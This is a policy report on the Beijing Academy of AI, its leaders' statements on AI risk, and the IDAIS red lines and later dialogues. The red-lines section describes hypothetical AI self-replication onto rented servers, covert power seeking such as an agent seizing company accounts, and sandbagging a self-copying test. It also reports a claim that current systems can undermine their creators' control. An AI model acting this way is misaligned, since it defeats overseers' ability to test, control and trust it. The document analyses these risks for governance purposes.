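*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Huang and Zhang both took part in the Beijing dialogue. Both want more work on safety. Huang has called for "investing as much in responding to risks" as in development, though he doubted that this was achievable. If applied to budgets, this would mean spending much more on safety than Zhang's figure of 10% to 15%.

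Zhang and Huang differ mainly on how far people can and should hold AI back. Zhang wants limits that no system may cross, and supervisors to enforce them. Huang has supported a pause, but his later comments suggest he expects AI to keep advancing and thinks people must improve their defenses and learn to live with it. In 2024, he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, much faster, and asked what would be left for humans to do.

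Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's current director, has discussed the more immediate risk that a robot could cause irreversible physical harm. This concern is why he wants safety tests for robots, but it doesn't indicate whether he shares Zhang's fear of extinction or Huang's hope for coexistence.

These statements are not necessarily BAAI policy. Zhang told Yicai that national interests should give way to human survival, but added that this was his own view. It would be a surprising official position for an institute that depends on government support. Huang's remarks carry more institutional weight because he is the current chairman, but his signature on the pause letter did not commit BAAI to a pause.

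Logogram doubts that such warnings are meant to reassure the West, because many of the statements by Huang and the other scientists it covers were in Chinese, for domestic audiences. But it thinks some Chinese experts may talk about safety partly to appear farsighted. Neither motive would make the warnings wrong, but the second is a good reason to look at what BAAI does as well.

### Building what they warn about

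On June 14, 2024, BAAI released a collection of open-source models and tools to promote AI development in China (Jiang, 2024). Less than two weeks later, the Financial Times published its interview with Zhang about the need for safeguards. Critics can reasonably ask why BAAI should help spread a technology that its founding chairman thinks could end humanity.

One reply is that stopping alone would achieve little, because companies in China and elsewhere would carry on and BAAI would lose some of its expertise and influence. This is a fair argument against expecting BAAI to withdraw from AI research, but it does not excuse neglecting safety, since BAAI could adopt Zhang's spending target on its own. Logogram argues that Huang's call for stronger defenses does not match how BAAI uses its resources, and that the institute "has not been a major producer" of safety research. Zhang did not say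 at the roundtable or in the Yicai interview what share of its budget BAAI spends on safety.

Zhang also has a financial interest in AI. In 2017, the year before BAAI's founding, he joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm that has invested in ByteDance. He was still an investment partner there in September 2025 (Li, 2025, *Roundtable on "The Development and Challenges of Large Model Technologies"*) and in September 2026.

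That interest could encourage him to exaggerate how powerful AI will become, but it gives him less reason to demand certification or international supervision, which could delay the products his firm invests in. The interest is more relevant to his optimism about the market. In September 2025, he said that adding computing power was still improving models and described a boom in data center construction, as 李 (2025) reported in *2025外滩大会*. A year later, he told Yicai that he still saw no bubble in AI infrastructure.

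His belief in rapid progress also helps explain his fear, since faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe. At the 2024 roundtable, he said that people who thought large models would soon reach their limits were not real practitioners.

### Are open models safer?

Zhang's support for open-source AI seems at odds with his warnings. He argued at the roundtable that openness helps researchers exchange ideas and makes models easier to "verify and review." Chinese developers still make a similar case, saying that cybersecurity teams can inspect open-weight models, modify them and use them for defense, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

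But attackers can modify the models too, and the research on elasticity suggests that a little more training can undo a model's safety training. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who took part in the roundtable, replied that people who intend to do harm will find a way whether a model is open or closed. That may be true of determined and well-funded groups, but a free model to run privately and retrain could make it much easier for others to do harm.

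By September 2026, Zhang had acknowledged this problem, telling Yicai that open-weight models are easier to fine-tune and carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because a model can be easier both to inspect and to misuse.

His certification proposal could reduce the risk of misuse if testers tried removing a model's safeguards themselves before its release.

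## The March 2024 Beijing dialogue and its red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss extreme risks from AI. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. IDAIS lists BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang among the signatories of the statement from that meeting. BAAI helped host the second dialogue five months later.

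### Two days in Beijing

The scientists met on March 10 and 11, 2024, at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, hosted the meeting with BAAI. The forum was then a project of the research group FAR.AI, and IDAIS reports that it takes no money from AI companies.

BAAI's role is less clear. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, names both hosts but does not say who paid, chose the guests or drafted the statement. BAAI's contacts in government and industry could have helped attract attendees for the second day, but some other participants were also well connected, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

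On the first day, the scientists described their research plans, discussed possible regulations and agreed on a statement. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The announcement reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name or quote any of them. This is weak evidence of official support, since organizers have reason to present their meeting as a success. Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, said in a speech that AI could threaten humanity's common interests. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese work on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that it found no new official position in the speech.

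### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with a warning that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes." The signatories then propose five red lines and say the list is incomplete. Each red line is a sentence or two long, and none includes a number.

The red line headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance." Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. A model would cross this line if it could rent a server, copy its own files there and start running without help, even if it never did so. The "approval and assistance" condition is harder to apply. If an engineer approves a plan and an AI then does all the work of training its successor, the AI has approval but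 hardly any assistance. Open-weight models raise another difficulty because their files are already public. To copy itself, an AI agent built on one may only need to download the files and operate a server.

The line on power seeking, which says that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence," is the vaguest. Unlike the line on replication, it restricts a system's actions rather than its abilities. If a company asks an AI agent to speed up its website and the agent requests another server, it gains resources, but few people would object. If the agent secretly takes control of every account in the company, most people would call that undue. The signatories do not say who should judge the cases in between, or whether the owner's permission is enough to make an increase in power acceptable.

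AI should also not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction," or help them violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers could test for this by giving two groups the same harmless but related task and letting one use the AI and the other only the internet. They would still have to decide how large a difference is substantial and for which users, since a model might help a biology student a great deal and an experienced virologist hardly at all.

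The signatories' red line on cyberattacks covers systems that can "autonomously" carry out attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm." A model that could break into a hospital's network and shut it down after a single instruction would probably cross this line. If a person chose the target and directed every step, the attack would be less clearly autonomous. "Serious" is also open to interpretation, since a loss that bankrupts a small firm might barely affect a bank.

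The red line on deception is much narrower than Zhang's later demand that AI never be able to deceive people. It applies to a system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines. For example, a model might recognize a test of self-copying and fail on purpose. Enforcing the other lines depends on this one, because a safety test is unreliable if the model can fake the result. It is also the hardest line to check, because a model that shows no deception in testing may be honest or may be hiding it well.

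The signatories recognized that the red lines needed more work and called for methods to put them into practice before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. The loose wording probably helped so many people agree, but it left the most difficult decisions to whoever writes the tests.

### How the lines would be enforced

The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. A government would then know about the most advanced AI within its borders and could stop people from distributing or running dangerous models. The statement does not propose specific thresholds. Developers can estimate computing power before training begins, but a threshold based on it could miss a small model with dangerous abilities. A threshold based on ability would cover that model, but only once someone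 had tested it.

The signatories also proposed that international auditors check whether each country's AI regulations meet a global standard. Developers in countries that fell short could lose access to global markets. The signatories thought this would effectively prevent anyone from developing or deploying systems that cross the lines, which seems optimistic. Losing foreign customers would not deter an army that builds AI for its own use, and it would have less effect on developers who give their models away. The threat would also be weak unless the largest markets took part.

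Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Tests are better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out, since a model may fail only because nobody found the right prompt. A proof would be more reassuring, but it would first require precise definitions of words like "unduly".

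The signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, but did not define safety research. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could get closer to one third by relabeling work it already does as safety research.

### Who signed

Concordia AI counted 24 signatories, while the IDAIS website now lists 25 people as having signed in Beijing. They include Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI's announcement describes Hinton as an attendee, but Concordia AI later wrote that a trip in July 2025 appeared to be his first visit to China, so he may have joined the Beijing meeting online.

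Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, the three people who have led BAAI, all signed. By signing, Wang endorsed a warning about existential risk that goes well beyond his public comments on robot safety.

Two other signatories came from large Chinese AI developers: Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Concordia AI considered their signatures notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. Tian Tian, the head of the AI company RealAI, also signed. BAAI had worked with Zhipu and RealAI, so it may have helped bring their leaders in, though none of the accounts confirms this. No one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic appears on the IDAIS list of Beijing signatories.

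The statement is a recommendation by individuals, so it does not bind anyone. Its Chinese title, which translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus," makes it sound more official than it is. It contains no penalties, and the signatories could not commit their governments to registration or audits. Concordia AI points out that Zhipu and ByteDance did not promise any concrete safety measures either. Concordia AI thinks the agreement could still give governments a foundation for negotiating their own red lines.

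### The later dialogues

The Safe AI Forum has held three more dialogues since Beijing, each with different partners:

| Dialogue | Partners | Main subject | BAAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | Red lines | Co-host; three leaders signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines | Zhang Hongjiang and Wang signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control | Not a host |
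| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Not a host |

The Venice meeting followed most directly from the one in Beijing. Participants worked on ways to enforce the red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They proposed that before deploying highly capable models, developers present a "safety case," a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and that independent auditors check the developers' work. They also wanted research into how countries could verify one another's claims about AI safety, which would make an international agreement less dependent on trust. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* cites the Beijing red lines as examples of limits that developers must show their systems will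 not cross. The signatories this time included Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher.

The scientists at the Shanghai meeting wrote that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) observed that earlier statements had treated the risks as largely in the future. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI's partial list of signatories includes researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory but nobody from BAAI.

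For its report on extreme risks that month, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models against the red lines and earlier warning signs in a framework it had written with Concordia AI. Concordia AI traces this work to ideas that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented in July 2024, so the work may not have come from the Beijing statement.

In September 2025, a separate group of campaigners published a call for governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. BAAI did not organize the call, but Bengio and Yi Zeng, who had both signed the Beijing statement, supported it, as did prominent people from outside AI, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

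In London, the scientists warned that people or groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that some damage was now likely. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full statement. In Beijing, the signatories had wanted no AI system to be capable of serious autonomous cyberattacks. Two years later, they were asking developers to give defenders early access to such systems, check users' identities and delay wider release where necessary. They also wanted governments and developers to put the rules for testing and delays in a legal agreement, because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

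The London signatories also cited controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial" help with planning virology experiments, compared with internet access alone. The wording is close to the Beijing red line on weapons, but planning an experiment is not designing a weapon. Without an agreed threshold, it is hard to say whether AI has crossed that line.

### Did the dialogue change policy?

Ya-Qin Zhang said at the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements to formulate policies and regulations. He would be well placed to know, but he co-founded the series, and FAR.AI's announcement does not say which policies he meant.

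Ten days after the Beijing meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the United States had introduced and China co-sponsored. This shows that the two governments could agree on general principles, but not that the scientists had persuaded them.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a more plausible example of influence. BAAI is a member, and the association's prominent experts include Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, who all signed the Beijing statement. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as the result of years of work by well-connected experts. According to the paper, Chinese participation in Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and in a global statement on extinction risk helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority. Many of the same people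 took part in several of these efforts, so the effect of the two-day Beijing dialogue would be hard to isolate.

### The BAAI Conference

The Beijing signatories called for more conferences and workshops on AI safety. BAAI had already been holding a large annual conference since 2019. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, describes it as arguably the country's most prestigious AI conference.

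In 2023 and 2024, the program included a forum on AI safety, where speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Chris Olah of Anthropic and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. Topics included "scalable oversight," which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for them to judge unaided, and "responsible scaling policies," under which companies test advanced models for severe risks and add safeguards accordingly. These three Western companies had speakers at BAAI's forum but no staff among the Beijing signatories, and giving a talk requires much less commitment than endorsing limits on one's own products.

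The conference has grown into a major public event with official support. Beijing's mayor spoke at the opening in 2025, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). BAAI said in a press release carried by the financial site Barchart (2026) that the June 2026 conference drew more than 10,000 people in person and over 5 million viewers online. Liu reported that it had 25 thematic seminars.

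AI safety was still on the agenda in 2026, alongside world models, AI agents and robots, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In a talk on security, Whitfield Diffie argued that AI could improve how people test cryptographic systems.

Another session shows a tension between the red lines and the field's ambitions. Wang joined a panel that discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. According to BAAI's press release, the panelists agreed that self-evolving AI might become a catalyst for future advances. Wang had signed a statement against AI that can improve itself without human approval and assistance. The two positions are compatible if people stay closely involved, but the press release does not mention that condition.

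### BAAI as a foreign partner

When *Chinese AISI Counterparts* came out, Britain and the United States had government AI safety institutes and China did not. The study therefore used English-language reports, Chinese-language web searches and Chinese government documents to look for government-linked Chinese organizations doing similar work. It identified five especially promising partners. BAAI worked in all three areas the study considered (technical research, standards and cooperation), but the study recommended it only for international cooperation and suggested CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory for safety evaluations.

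According to the study, BAAI's most significant contribution to AI safety was probably its work to promote international cooperation. The study cited the IDAIS meetings and the conference forums as evidence, and also noted the concerns that Huang and Zhang had expressed about extreme risks. Huang also represented BAAI as a vice-chair of a Chinese expert committee on AI security and governance, and Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, chaired an international working group on a standard for evaluating language models.

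The study also warned that some forms of cooperation could do more harm than good, and that Chinese and Western institutions sometimes mean different things by "safety." At the time, the safety categories on BAAI's FlagEval platform covered help with cyberattacks and other crimes, and content that "maliciously slanders" the Chinese Communist Party. A foreign institute could work with BAAI on preventing cyberattacks without accepting political censorship as a safety goal, but the two sides would have to agree on those terms before sharing tests.

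The study describes another state-backed laboratory, Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, as less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military. The study's latest cited sources date from October 2024. In March 2025, the US government put BAAI on the Entity List over alleged support for military modernization. The accusation remains disputed, but an American institute following the study's advice today would have to take it into account.

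Foreign governments can now also approach the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI. BAAI belongs to it, but Singer and colleagues regard Tsinghua as its center. The association's listed address and phone number are at the university.
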